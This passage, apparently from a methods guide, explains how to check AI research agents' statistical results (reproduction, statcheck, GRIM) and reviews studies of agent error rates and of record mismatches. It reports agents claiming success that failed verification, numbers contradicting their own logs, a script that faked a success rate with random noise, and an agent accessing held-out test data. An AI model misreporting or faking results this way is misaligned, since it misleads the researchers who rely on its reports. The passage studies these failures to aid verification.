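Suppose the second worker gets 0.231. To find out which analysis is wrong, the checker compares their intermediate results in order. The file hashes match. Both workers count 66 patients in the session file and get the same weekly hours for each. The first difference is that the highest mobility score in the agent's table is 99, while the second worker's table has no score above the top of the scale. That difference alone may explain any later ones.

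The checker confirms this by correcting only that step in the agent's script and running it again. If the result is now 0.231, the code 99 explains the whole gap. If it is 0.30, there is at least one more difference to find.

Chen and colleagues' system follows a similar rule. When the reference analysis is at fault, the system returns to the earliest step affected and redoes everything after it. When the second agent is at fault, a fresh reproduction replaces its work. Even if the two analyses agree, the comparing agent goes back to the evidence to check assumptions both may share, such as the time period or the company. These comparisons exposed a defect in 5.9% of the finance candidates and 16.2% of the law candidates.

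Kohler and colleagues also automated the search for causes. When a result didn't match, a language model compared the original code with the agent's code, described the difference and traced its source. It attributed the largest share of differences to papers whose descriptions were incomplete or contradicted their own code, and the second largest to mistakes by the reproducing agents. Other differences arose because data were missing or the extracted description left something out.

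In practice, it is hard to separate a paper's fault from an agent's. One paper didn't explain how its data coded political parties. One agent assumed that the code for Democrats was 100, and another correctly assumed it was 200. The missing explanation did much more damage to the first agent's results.

The system found differences more reliably than it identified their source. The researchers checked 53 of the reported differences by hand and confirmed 49 as meaningful. Among those 49, they agreed with the stated source in 33 cases, were unsure about 10 and disagreed with 6. The attributions also varied by model. On a set of 334 differences, GPT-5.4 attributed 33% to the reproducing agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 45% to it. A checker can therefore be fairly confident about where such a system locates a difference, but should judge for themselves who made the mistake, if anyone did,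 because two sound analyses can differ over something as minor as a software default.

### Checks that need only the report

A checker without the data or the code can still test whether the numbers in a report are consistent with one another. If they are not, at least one is wrong or misdescribed.

Suppose the clinic's report gives b = 0.42, a standard error of 0.20 and 60 patients, so that t is again 2.10. A regression with one predictor has 58 degrees of freedom, the number of patients minus the two quantities that the model estimates (the slope and the intercept). The degrees of freedom determine which t distribution to use. With T standing for a value drawn from that distribution,

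$$p=2\times P(T\geq 2.10)\approx 0.040$$

The factor of 2 accounts for equally extreme results in the other direction. In the statistics program R, `2*pt(-2.10, 58)` gives the same p-value.

The inputs are rounded, so the recomputed p-value is approximate. The unrounded coefficient could be between 0.415 and 0.425, and the unrounded standard error between 0.195 and 0.205. The smallest possible t is 0.415 / 0.205 = 2.02 and the largest is 0.425 / 0.195 = 2.18, which give p-values of about 0.048 and 0.033. A reported p = 0.04 falls within this range, but p = 0.01 would not.

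A checker who used 60 degrees of freedom by mistake would get almost the same answer, a p-value of 0.040 and a range of 0.033 to 0.047. In small samples the degrees of freedom matter much more. Suppose the 60 rows came from 12 patients with five rows each. Averaging each patient's rows leaves 12 data points and 10 degrees of freedom. Even if the coefficient and standard error stayed the same, p would rise to about 0.062, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

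This kind of check can catch an agent that mixes numbers from different runs. If the report combined the coefficient and standard error from the clinic's first run with the p-value of 0.25 from the second, the mismatch would be obvious. But the clinic's agent took all its numbers from the first run, so they are consistent and pass the check.

The program statcheck automates the calculation. It converts an article to plain text, searches for results in American Psychological Association (APA) style, such as "t(28) = 2.14, p = .04", recomputes each p-value and flags any that doesn't match the reported one (Nuijten and Polanin, 2020). It reports a more serious error when the mismatch changes whether the result is statistically significant. It also allows for rounding, so a reported t of 2.5 can stand for anything from 2.45 to 2.54.

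Human authors often make such errors. Nuijten and Polanin ran the program on 402 meta-analyses, studies that combine the results of earlier ones. It could read results in 87 of them. Of these, 39% contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and 8% contained one that might have changed a conclusion.

Statcheck can flag a result that was handled properly. If the clinic's agent tested 20 outcomes and multiplied each p-value by 20 to correct for this, it would report p = 0.80 next to t = 2.10, and statcheck would flag the mismatch. If the agent made no correction, statcheck would accept p = 0.04. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, considers accepting the uncorrected p-value the worse problem, because the result then appears to have been checked.

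One-sided tests, which count extreme results in only one direction, also cause problems. The program accepts a halved p-value if the article contains a term like "one-tailed". But if the researchers predicted a negative effect and found a positive one with a two-sided p-value of 0.04, the correct one-sided p-value is 1 − 0.04/2 = 0.98. Statcheck wrongly flags this value, according to *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, from the program's manual.

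Nuijten and Polanin put statcheck's overall accuracy at 96% to 99.9%, depending on the settings, but Böschen cites a reanalysis of the same validation study in which it caught only 52% of the errors. Both sides have an interest in the matter, since Nuijten helped develop statcheck and Böschen developed a rival tool. Böschen's main objection, which is easy to verify, is that the program skips results that depart even slightly from the expected format, for example by using a semicolon instead of a comma before the p-value. It also skips results given as a coefficient and a standard error, so it would never check the clinic's claim in its present form. According to the statcheck website, the program usually can't find statistics in tables, where most regression results appear. Users can avoid much of this by telling the agent to write results in the form "t(58) = 2.10, p = .04".

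GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, tests averages instead of p-values. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) uses the fact that whole-number scores add up to a whole number. Suppose the clinic's mobility scale uses whole numbers and the report gives a mean of 71.36 for 60 patients. The total should be about 71.36 × 60 = 4,281.6. A total of 4,281 gives a mean of 71.35, and 4,282 gives 71.37, so no set of 60 whole-number scores has a mean that rounds to 71.36.

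More generally, if N patients have a mean M reported to D decimal places, some whole number must lie in the interval

$$\left[(M-0.5\times 10^{-D})\,N,\ (M+0.5\times 10^{-D})\,N\right)$$

The interval runs from 4,281.3 to 4,281.9 and contains no whole number. There may be a harmless explanation. The mean is possible with 59 patients, since 4,210 / 59 rounds to 71.36, so the agent may have left out one patient with a missing score and still reported the full sample size.

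Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology articles, 71 of which contained means they could test. In 36 of these, at least one mean was impossible. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error.

The test loses power as samples grow. With 60 patients, 40 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can't occur, so a randomly mistyped mean has a 60% chance of passing. From 100 patients upward, practically every mean reported to two decimals passes. Percentages remain testable in larger samples. A report that 29.1% of 847 people agreed must be wrong, because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%.

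False alarms usually come from a wrong assumption about the data. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) gives the example of ages, which may have been recorded in fractions of a year. It also describes a dispute over a study of whether men can smell sexual arousal in women. A critic found several impossible means, and the researchers replied that each participant's score was the average of two or three ratings. The test should therefore have used two or three times the number of participants, which made some of those means possible.

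Dropping a trailing zero can also change the test's result. With 16 participants, a mean of 3.4 is possible but a mean of 3.40 is not. Python prints 3.40 as 3.4 by default, so the checker may not know how precise an agent's reported mean is. Brown and Heathers note that when a mean fails, the test can't supply the correct one. Finding it requires going back to the original data.

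## How often do agents' findings survive a check against the data?

Several research groups have checked agents' reported findings, and the share that held up ranges from zero to nearly 100%. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none passed verification. A different test confirmed 98% of one system's claims. Much of this variation comes from differences in what each group counted as correct.

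### Kosmos: 102 statements from three reports

Mitchener and colleagues developed Kosmos, the system that works on a dataset for up to 12 hours. To test its accuracy, they asked expert scientists to judge 102 statements from three of its reports. The paper gives the results only as percentages, but just one set of whole-number counts matches them and adds up to 102.

| Basis of the statement | Judged accurate | Implied count |
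|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Scientific literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation (synthesis) | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 74% to 92% for the data-analysis statements and from 36% to 77% for the interpretations. The true uncertainty is larger because statements from the same report share a dataset and often the same cleaning code.

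The evaluator had the report and the dataset but not the agent's code, and wrote a new Python analysis to check each data-analysis statement. The check was not blind, because the evaluator knew the reported result. The numbers did not have to match exactly. The evaluator only had to judge whether the new analysis supported the central idea of the claim.

Evaluators could answer "supported", "refuted" or "unsure". According to the paper's Methods, the developers reviewed every "unsure" answer. If the statement was unclear or lacked information, they clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. Readers of a Kosmos report get no such help, so the share of statements they could confirm as written is probably lower than 85.5%.

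Evaluators had to judge the interpretations without analyzing any data and assume that the results behind them were correct. The 57.9% is therefore the share of interpretations that followed from the stated results, whether or not those results were right. If each interpretation depended on one data-analysis result, and the two kinds of error were independent, about half of the interpretations would follow from a result that was itself correct (0.855 × 0.579 ≈ 0.50).

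Mitchener and colleagues chose the three reports themselves and call them representative, but don't explain how they chose them. The instructions to evaluators do describe the statements as a random sample. The evaluators are also called independent, but the contributions list doesn't identify who judged the 102 statements. It credits ten co-authors with scientific evaluation of Kosmos's output, and some of them had supplied datasets.

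The paper includes a few of the verdicts. One evaluator exactly reproduced a correlation between two substances in mouse brains (r = 0.744, p = 0.149 after controlling for a third). Another refuted a "very strong" negative correlation between carnosine (one of the same substances) and a type of fat. The agent had somehow mixed up some of the mice's values. In the evaluator's own analysis, the correlation was slight, with p around 0.3.

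Each group had only five or six mice, so even a correctly computed correlation could easily be a coincidence. The evaluators were not asked to consider this.

### Three hypotheses against random genes

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, did ask. They had Kosmos analyze three public datasets on radiation biology, took one hypothesis from each, and rebuilt the analysis behind it. They then compared each result with a null model, a simulation of what chance alone would give. Theirs replaced the genes that Kosmos had named with genes drawn at random from the same data. The empirical p-value is

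$$p=\frac{\text{number of random draws that do at least as well as the named genes}}{\text{number of random draws}}$$

| Hypothesis | Sample | Recomputed result | Random draws | Empirical p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict the response of p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage | 4 cell lines | ρ = −0.40 | 10,000 sets of five genes | 0.756 |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation represses one group of genes | 16 cell lines | r = 0.23 | 10,000 genes | 0.341 |
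| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | 16 cell lines | r = 0.70 | 10,000 genes | 0.0039 |
| A 12-gene score predicts the return of prostate cancer | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 5,000 sets of 12 genes | 0.0166 |
| The same score, judged by its hazard ratio | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 5,000 sets of 12 genes | 0.374 |

The first result uses Spearman's ρ, a correlation between ranks. If d is the difference between a cell line's rank on one measure and its rank on the other, then for n lines without ties

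$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, and 18 of those give a ρ of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other. Chance therefore produces a result this strong 75% of the time, almost exactly as often as the random genes did. Even a perfect match or a perfect reversal, which covers 2 of the 24 rankings, would give p = 0.083, so no result from four cell lines could have reached p < 0.05. Because these data couldn't have confirmed the hypothesis, Nusrat and Nusrat go too far in calling it refuted.

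The CDO1 result rests on 16 cell lines and a much larger correlation, 0.70. The usual formula gives t = 3.67 and a p-value of about 0.0025. Comparing CDO1 with random genes is a tougher test because breast cancer cell lines come in subtypes that differ in many genes at once. If a subtype responds strongly to radiation, any gene that is more active in that subtype will correlate with the response. If subtype differences fully explained the CDO1 result, many random genes would have reached 0.70, but only 39 in 10,000 did.

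The random-gene test may be weak evidence for CDO1, because about 78 genes in a dataset of 20,000 would correlate as strongly. If Kosmos searched thousands of genes and reported one of the best, that gene would almost certainly pass. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same data as Kosmos, so only new cell lines can show whether the relationship is general. The OGT failure is also uncertain, because they rebuilt the gene groups with their own method and may not have recovered the ones Kosmos used.

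They classified the prostate cancer score as ambiguous. Its concordance, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher score relapses first, was 0.613. That was higher than the concordance of 98% of random scores, but only modestly better than guessing (0.5). The ordinary test gave p = 0.007 for its hazard ratio, the relative rate of relapse per extra point of score, but 37% of random gene sets had an effect at least as large.

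However, a hazard ratio depends on the units of the score, just as the clinic's b depended on whether time was measured in hours or minutes. A random set whose average hardly varies between patients can have a huge hazard ratio without ranking them any better. Nusrat and Nusrat describe no rescaling to correct for this, so the concordance is the better guide, and it favours the score.

### Does the paper match its own code?

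Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSCORE*, checked far more claims against a more basic standard. Their checker, FabScore, uses a coding agent to compare a paper with the code behind it. The agent first lists every number in the tables and results sections, along with the figure labels, and treats each as a claim. It then reads the code and any existing logs, which settles some claims, and runs the experiments for the rest. Each claim ends up with one of six verdicts:

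- Verified: the code, the logs or a new run support the claim.
- Data fabrication: the code used different data from the data in the paper.
- Experiment fabrication: the code follows a different procedure.
- Result fabrication: the number differs from the one the code produced.
- No code files: the agent can't find the relevant code.
- Insufficient evidence: the agent finds some code but can't reach a conclusion.

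If several kinds of fabrication apply, the agent records the one that comes earliest in the workflow. "Fabrication" is broader here than in "fabricated number" and includes coding bugs and numbers copied from the wrong run, so "mismatch" is a better description.

The researchers applied FabScore to 6,978 claims in 144 AI-written papers from three automated systems and Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author. FabScore verified 50.0% of the claims, found mismatches in 21.2% and could not settle 28.8%.

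| Source | Claims | Verified | Unsettled | Mismatched | Papers with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 1,271 | 83% | 4% | 14% | 43% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 530 | 42% | 7% | 51% | 50% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2,438 | 20% | 69% | 12% | 59% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1,387 | 30% | 17% | 54% | 82% |
| FARS (2026) | 1,352 | 98% | 2% | 0.4% | 10% |

The accepted conference papers look much better than the rejected ones mostly because FabScore couldn't settle two-thirds of the accepted papers' claims. Among the claims it did settle, 37% were mismatched in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones.

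FARS, the newest system, has by far the lowest rate, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest that better models and a more elaborate design may explain it. Age isn't the only factor, since AI Scientist is the oldest system but did better than MLR-Agent, probably because it edits ready-made code templates instead of writing code from scratch.

Most mismatches (1,174 of 1,479) concerned the experiment. In 45% of these, the code used a fixed or simulated value in place of part of the experiment. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5% for its method, but its script produced that number by adding random noise to 0.85, so a re-run would seem to confirm it.

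In 86% of the 206 result mismatches, the agent's claim contradicted a log or results file that the agent had already saved. In 10%, the claim contradicted the results of a new run. This is another reason to check a number against the saved files before recomputing it.

Human experts reviewed the mismatches that FabScore found in 30 papers. When FabScore used Claude Code as its coding agent, the experts confirmed 142 of 144 mismatches, a precision of 98.6%. They did not look for mismatches that FabScore had missed, so its recall is unknown. When FabScore used Codex instead, it flagged 337 claims in the same papers, and the experts confirmed 270. Unless Codex merely split the same errors into more claims, Claude Code found at most about half of the mismatches. The researchers used Claude Code for all 144 papers, so the 21.2% figure is probably too low.

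### One clinical analysis, 18 times

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's results with a published study that followed 7,802 eyes treated for a form of macular degeneration. The study's data and R script are public. The researchers gave the data to Claude Sonnet 4.6 through three products: an ordinary chat, a coding tool and the more autonomous Cowork. The agent planned the analysis itself in nine runs, followed a detailed plan in another nine, and only produced research questions in the remaining nine.

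Simple estimates were reliable. The median time for an eye to reach good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years each time. Results from the regression model, which relates that time to the eye's initial vision, were less reliable. In the published analysis, an eye that started five letters better on the eye chart reached good vision at 1.434 times the rate.

Sixteen runs reported this hazard ratio, and 11 of them matched the published value to within 1%. Five of those 11 gave it per letter (1.075) instead of per five letters. The two forms are equivalent because 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.44, but a program that compared only the numbers would have rejected all five.

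Eleven of the 16 runs got the right hazard ratio, but six of those analyzed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 because their code excluded eyes exactly on the eligibility limit. Four of the other five included the number of injections in the model, although the plan ruled this out and explained why. The success rate is therefore 11 out of 16 if only the hazard ratio has to be right, 5 if the set of eyes must also be right, and 1 if the variables must be right too.

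None of these mistakes produced an error message. When the agent planned its own analysis, all six runs in the chat and the coding tool excluded the same 184 eyes, so comparing those runs would not have exposed the problem.

One Cowork run had larger errors. It split the follow-up periods into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which raised the concordance from 0.749 to 0.867 and made the model look better than it was. It also reversed the direction of another hazard ratio, and the agent then wrote that eyes with better initial vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for less time. Wu and colleagues rated eight of the 17 written summaries fully satisfactory. In one of the others, the agent recommended a drug for an outcome on which the published study had found no drug effect.

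The published analysis is an imperfect standard. Wu and colleagues found that it does not account for the link between two eyes of the same patient, and that several variables violate the model's assumption of a constant hazard ratio over time. A more careful agent could have reached a different result for good reasons.

The researchers also tested whether the model had memorized the answers during training. It could recall the published figures of 5,978 eyes and 1.43, but many of its runs returned different figures, so it was evidently not copying them.

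### Choosing the test without help

The agents in these clinical runs knew which outcomes to analyze and, half the time, which model to fit. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) left the choice of method entirely to the agent. Its benchmark, P-Bench, contains 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. Each supplies a question, a dataset and a description of the variables. The agent must pick a statistical test, run it in R, and report a p-value and whether to reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. The answers come from logged runs of the reference analyses, which experts then reviewed.

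The researchers scored each answer in two ways. The Raw score requires only the correct decision. The Strict score also requires a p-value close to the reference. To measure closeness, they convert each p-value to the z-score that would produce it in a two-sided test,

$$z(p)=\Phi^{-1}(1-p/2)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and allow a difference of less than 0.5. If the reference were the clinic's p = 0.04, any answer between about 0.011 and 0.05 would pass.

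| Model | Easy tasks: Raw | Easy tasks: Strict | Hard tasks: Raw | Hard tasks: Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

A task counts as hard if it needs a more demanding method, such as survival analysis, or if the researchers planted problems like outliers in the data. They trained their own model, Fisher-R1, on simulated problems of the same kind. It is much smaller than the other two models, so specialized training helps.

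When GPT-5.4 made the right decision on the hard tasks, it also got close to the reference p-value just over half the time. Some of the correct decisions must have been lucky, since there are only two options.

In one task, GPT-5.4 was asked whether tumours with more mutations also contain a higher proportion of cancer cells. It noticed a few extreme values but fitted an ordinary regression anyway, and those values produced a highly significant relationship. A rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, showed no such relationship.

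Miao and colleagues also examined the 213 of 425 tasks on which a smaller version of Fisher-R1 missed the Strict standard. In 78 cases it specified the model or study design wrongly, in 65 it mishandled problems in the data, and in 36 it failed to complete the analysis properly. They found no case in which it chose the right rows, variables and model but miscalculated the p-value.

A Strict failure isn't always a mistake, because each task has only one reference p-value, and the researchers accept that several methods may be defensible for the same question. The benchmark also tests one hypothesis at a time, so it can't detect when an agent tries 20 outcomes and reports the best.

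### Errors in newer systems

Research from November 2026 describes individual errors in more recent systems but doesn't give comparable success rates. In *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI*, Hashimoto and Tomai (2026) had a team of nine agents run 100 analyses of measurements from published papers, then checked the stored records. At least some of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

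Twelve of the analyses predicted zT, a measure of how well a material converts heat into electricity. Some papers instead report Z, which has to be multiplied by the temperature to get zT. In six of the 12 analyses, the data still contained unconverted Z values, which were too small by a factor of several hundred. They made up at most 2.3% of the rows, and removing them changed R², the share of variation the model explains, by no more than 0.03. In another analysis, the agents attached temperatures to the wrong materials because they assumed two tables listed their rows in the same order. The system had quality-control agents, but these errors still reached the stored records.

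In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) recorded every step of their system's work so that separate audit agents could inspect it. In one audit, the agents found that the system had accessed the test data while developing a model. Test data should stay hidden until the end, because a model tuned to them will look more accurate than it is. The researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the access and repeated the affected work. They also planted false claims to see how many the auditors would catch, but this doesn't measure how often the system itself gets things wrong.

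### Why the rates can't be pooled

Averaging these results would be meaningless, because the studies counted different things and tested them against different standards.

| Study | Unit | What "correct" meant | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchener and colleagues | Data-analysis statement | A new analysis supports the central idea | 85.5% |
| Nusrat and Nusrat | Hypothesis | The named genes beat random genes | One of three clearly, and only in part |
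| Chen, Zhao and colleagues | Number or figure label | The paper matches its code and logs | 50.0%, with 28.8% unsettled |
| Wu and colleagues | Complete run | The result matches a published analysis | 11, 5 or 1 of 16 |
| Miao and colleagues | Task | Same decision as the reference / also a similar p-value | 75% / 47% for GPT-5.4 over all tasks |

The same claim can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose an agent correctly computes ρ = −0.40 from four cell lines and reports a weak negative correlation. FabScore would verify the number, and a Kosmos evaluator could reproduce it, but the claim would fail a comparison with random genes.

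The percentages also have different denominators. The Kosmos developers resolved unclear statements before calculating theirs, while Chen, Zhao and colleagues kept unsettled claims in the FabScore total. Excluding those claims would raise FabScore's share of verified claims from 50% to 70%.

Pooling would also overstate how much evidence there is. The 6,978 claims in the FabScore study come from 144 papers, and one faulty script can make every number in a table wrong. The 16 hazard ratios all come from one dataset and one model.

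The studies that traced errors to their causes (Wu and colleagues, Miao and colleagues, and Hashimoto and Tomai) found few or no mistakes in the arithmetic. The agents mostly went wrong earlier, when choosing rows, variables and units or matching values to the right records. A checker should therefore examine the table that went into the model before checking the calculations.

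## What do swapped, mislabelled or duplicated records do to a correlation?

An agent can choose the right model and do the arithmetic correctly but still report a wrong correlation because some values in its table belong to other records. Such errors often weaken a real relationship, but they can also reverse its sign or make unrelated variables appear correlated. For the common types of error, simple algebra is enough to predict which of these effects to expect.

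### One swap among eight records

Suppose a study has eight patients, and a clerk types the first and last patients' y values into each other's rows.

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| True y | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Recorded y | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

The correlation formula is easier to work with here when written with sums:

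$$r=\frac{S_{xy}}{\sqrt{S_{xx}S_{yy}}},\qquad S_{xy}=\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})$$

S_xx and S_yy are the corresponding sums of squares for x and y, and both equal 42. With the true values, S_xy is 3, so r = 3/42 = 0.07 and p is about 0.87. The single swap in the recorded values raises S_xy to 38, so r = 0.90 and p is about 0.002.

Before a swap, records i and j contribute x_i y_i + x_j y_j to the sum of products. Afterwards they contribute x_i y_j + x_j y_i. The difference is −(x_i − x_j)(y_i − y_j), and nothing else in the formula changes, because each column still holds the same numbers. The change in r is therefore exactly

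$$\Delta r=-\frac{(x_i-x_j)(y_i-y_j)}{\sqrt{S_{xx}S_{yy}}}$$

For the first and last patients this is −(1 − 8)(7 − 2)/42, or +0.83. The number of patients, both means and both standard deviations stay the same, so a checker who compares only those will find nothing wrong.

Swapping two patients always raises r if the pair is discordant, meaning that the one with the higher x has the lower y, and lowers r if the pair is concordant, meaning that one patient is higher on both. The first and last patients are discordant, so swapping them raised r. If the clerk had swapped the second and seventh patients instead, r would have been −0.76, with p = 0.03.

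These are the two most damaging swaps in the table. Of the 28 possible swaps, 13 raise r and 15 lower it, but only these two bring p below 0.05. Averaged over all possible pairs, a swap changes r by −2r/(n − 1), which is −0.02 here. Swaps therefore weaken a correlation slightly on average, but a single swap can change it a lot when the sample is small.

### Randomly mismatched records

A faulty join can mispair many records at once. Suppose a share m of the patients each receive the y value of another, randomly chosen patient. The correctly paired records still show the true relationship. Among the mismatched ones, x and y are unrelated, so on average they add almost nothing to S_xy. If the wrong values are just a reshuffling of the right ones, the standard deviations don't change, and

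$$r_{\text{observed}}\approx(1-m)\,r_{\text{true}}$$

In a table of 8,000 rows, 400 random swaps affect a tenth of the rows and lower r by about a tenth, which agrees with the average effect of a single swap. The regression coefficient shrinks by the same factor.

If the clinic's first result (r = 0.27, p = 0.04, 60 patients) is correct, a join that mismatched six patients at random would lower the expected correlation to 0.24 and raise p to about 0.07. A checker who went only by the 0.05 threshold might conclude that the finding had disappeared.

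Mismatched records typically weaken the relationships between variables but leave each variable's distribution intact, as Slawski, West and colleagues (2023) note in *A General Framework for Regression with Mismatched Data Based on Mixture Modeling*. They trace work on the problem back to a 1965 paper by Neter and colleagues. In *Linear Regression with Sparsely Permuted Data*, Slawski and Ben-David (2017) explain that even a small share of mismatches makes ordinary regression inconsistent, which means that its estimate settles on a wrong value as the sample grows, so more data doesn't solve the problem.

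The factor 1 − m assumes that the wrong partner is a random one. In practice, programs often link files on characteristics like birth year, sex and occupation, so the wrong person resembles the right one. Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, give a more general formula, which holds if correctly and falsely linked records have the same mean and variance of x:

$$b_{\text{observed}}=(1-m)\,b_{\text{true links}}+m\,b_{\text{false links}}$$

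When mismatches are random, the slope among the false links is zero. If 20% of the links are false but still show half the true slope, the observed slope is 90% of the true one instead of 80%. False links with a steeper slope than the true one would inflate the result, and those with a negative enough slope would reverse its sign. Errors may also be more common at certain values of x, a case that *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (2025) examines. If they concentrate among patients with very high or very low x, the damage is usually greater than a factor of 1 − m, because those patients contribute most to S_xy.

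Record linkage can produce more false pairs than true ones. Robach and colleagues linked two waves of an Italian household survey, with about 20,000 people in each. When they paired all records that agreed on every available characteristic, they got 8,289 true pairs and 49,350 false ones, so 86% of the pairs were false. If the mismatches were random, a correlation of 0.50 would shrink to 0.07.

Keeping only the most certain links distorts results in a different way. In the survey's data for one region, where 898 people appeared in both waves, the researchers regressed expected retirement age in 2014 on the same people's answers in 2012. A lenient cutoff let in false links that distorted the slope, while a very strict one distorted it differently because mainly unusual people remained. The researchers chose a cutoff in between, which kept 282 pairs, of which 16% were still false.

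### Rows out of step

A mismatch can affect every row, for instance when a program sorts one column but not the others. SAS's *Permutation tests and independent sorting of data* demonstrates this with the heights and weights of 19 students, which have a correlation of 0.88. When only the weights are sorted, the correlation is 0.06 in ascending order and −0.09 in descending order.

Sorting each column separately is worse, because it pairs the lowest x with the lowest y, and so on up to the highest. In the eight-record example, this gives r = 1.00. Sorting y alone has the same effect there, because the table is already in order of x.

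Moving a column down by one row gives each patient the previous patient's value. If the rows are in no particular order, the correlation falls to about zero. If they are sorted by x, or follow a trend over time, neighbouring rows are similar and much of the correlation may remain. The shift can also raise the correlation. In the eight-record table, moving y down one row, with the last value going to the top, raises r from 0.07 to 0.55 (p = 0.16). Hashimoto and Tomai's agents made an error of this kind when they matched temperatures to materials by row order.

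### Flipped group labels

Many claims compare two groups, such as treated and untreated patients. A label flip puts a record in the wrong group. The effect of label flips depends on the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of "treated" labels that are correct, and the negative predictive value (NPV), which is the share of "untreated" labels that are correct.

Let μ₁ be the true average outcome of treated patients and μ₀ that of untreated patients. If the flips are unrelated to the outcome, each labelled group is a mixture:

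$$\bar{y}_{\text{labelled treated}}=\text{PPV}\,\mu_1+(1-\text{PPV})\,\mu_0$$

$$\bar{y}_{\text{labelled untreated}}=(1-\text{NPV})\,\mu_1+\text{NPV}\,\mu_0$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$\text{observed difference}=(\text{PPV}+\text{NPV}-1)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) credits this result to a 1973 paper by Aigner. If the two groups are equally large and a share q of each has the wrong label, PPV and NPV both equal 1 − q, and the factor is 1 − 2q. Flipping 10% of the labels therefore removes 20% of the difference. That is twice the loss from randomly mismatching 10% of the records, because a mismatched record still gets the right label half the time. At q = 0.5 the difference disappears, and above that it changes sign.

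Flipping group labels weakens an association more when one group is small. In a simulation from *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error*, misclassifying 10% of the records cut an association from 0.140 to 0.093. That is a loss of a third, compared with a fifth when the groups are equal in size. A 20% to 80% split between the groups would produce that loss, because even a low error rate in the large group puts many wrong members in the small one.

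Farahat used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, then compared their pay. Among the tenth of postings where remote work was rarest, the model wrongly labelled 10 of 3,502 non-remote jobs as remote, an error rate of 0.3%. But it labelled only 26 jobs remote, so those 10 errors made up 38% of the jobs in the remote group. With a PPV of 0.62 and an NPV of 0.99, the factor is 0.60, so the true pay gap of 0.42 on a logarithmic scale (about 52% higher pay for remote jobs) should have shrunk to 0.25.

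The gap shrank to 0.14, mainly because the errors were not random. The model tended to miss remote jobs with long descriptions, which were often better paid. In the tenth of postings where remote work was most common, it missed 44 of the 60 remote jobs, and those paid better than the ones it identified. The gap in that tenth changed from +0.050 to −0.036. Random errors at the same rates would only have reduced it to 0.03, so the reversal came from which jobs the model missed.

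These figures use the employer's own entry in the "remote" field as the truth, but that entry is also unreliable. Farahat's audit found that 86% of the postings the model seemed to have wrongly labelled remote were remote according to their text.

Purely random flips make a real difference harder to detect, but *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* notes that they are not expected to raise the false-positive rate, at least in simple comparisons. A checker who finds random flips in the data behind a significant result usually has more reason to think the reported effect is smaller than the real one than to think it is a false positive.

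### Reversed labels and scales

If every label is wrong, PPV and NPV are both zero and the factor is −1, so the treated group's advantage appears as a disadvantage of the same size.

Reverse coding a scale also flips the sign of the correlation. If a questionnaire runs from 1 to 5 and the file stores 6 − x instead of x, every above-average value becomes equally far below average, and vice versa. S_xy changes sign while S_xx and S_yy stay the same. If the clinic's scale ran backwards, the first run's result would change from b = 0.42 and t = 2.10 to b = −0.42 and t = −2.10. The standard error of 0.20 and the two-sided p-value of 0.04 would not change.

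This error can be hard to notice because the strength of the correlation looks normal. But if only one of the clinic's two equally large branches stores the scale backwards, the correlations in the two branches will have opposite signs, and the combined correlation can fall close to zero if the branches have similar patients. If one branch's patients attend more physiotherapy on average, the combined correlation can have either sign, because the reversal usually also creates an artificial difference in average score between the branches.

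### Errors that depend on the outcome or the group

People sometimes assign labels after seeing the results. A doctor deciding whether a borderline patient "completed" a treatment may be more likely to say yes if the patient has recovered.

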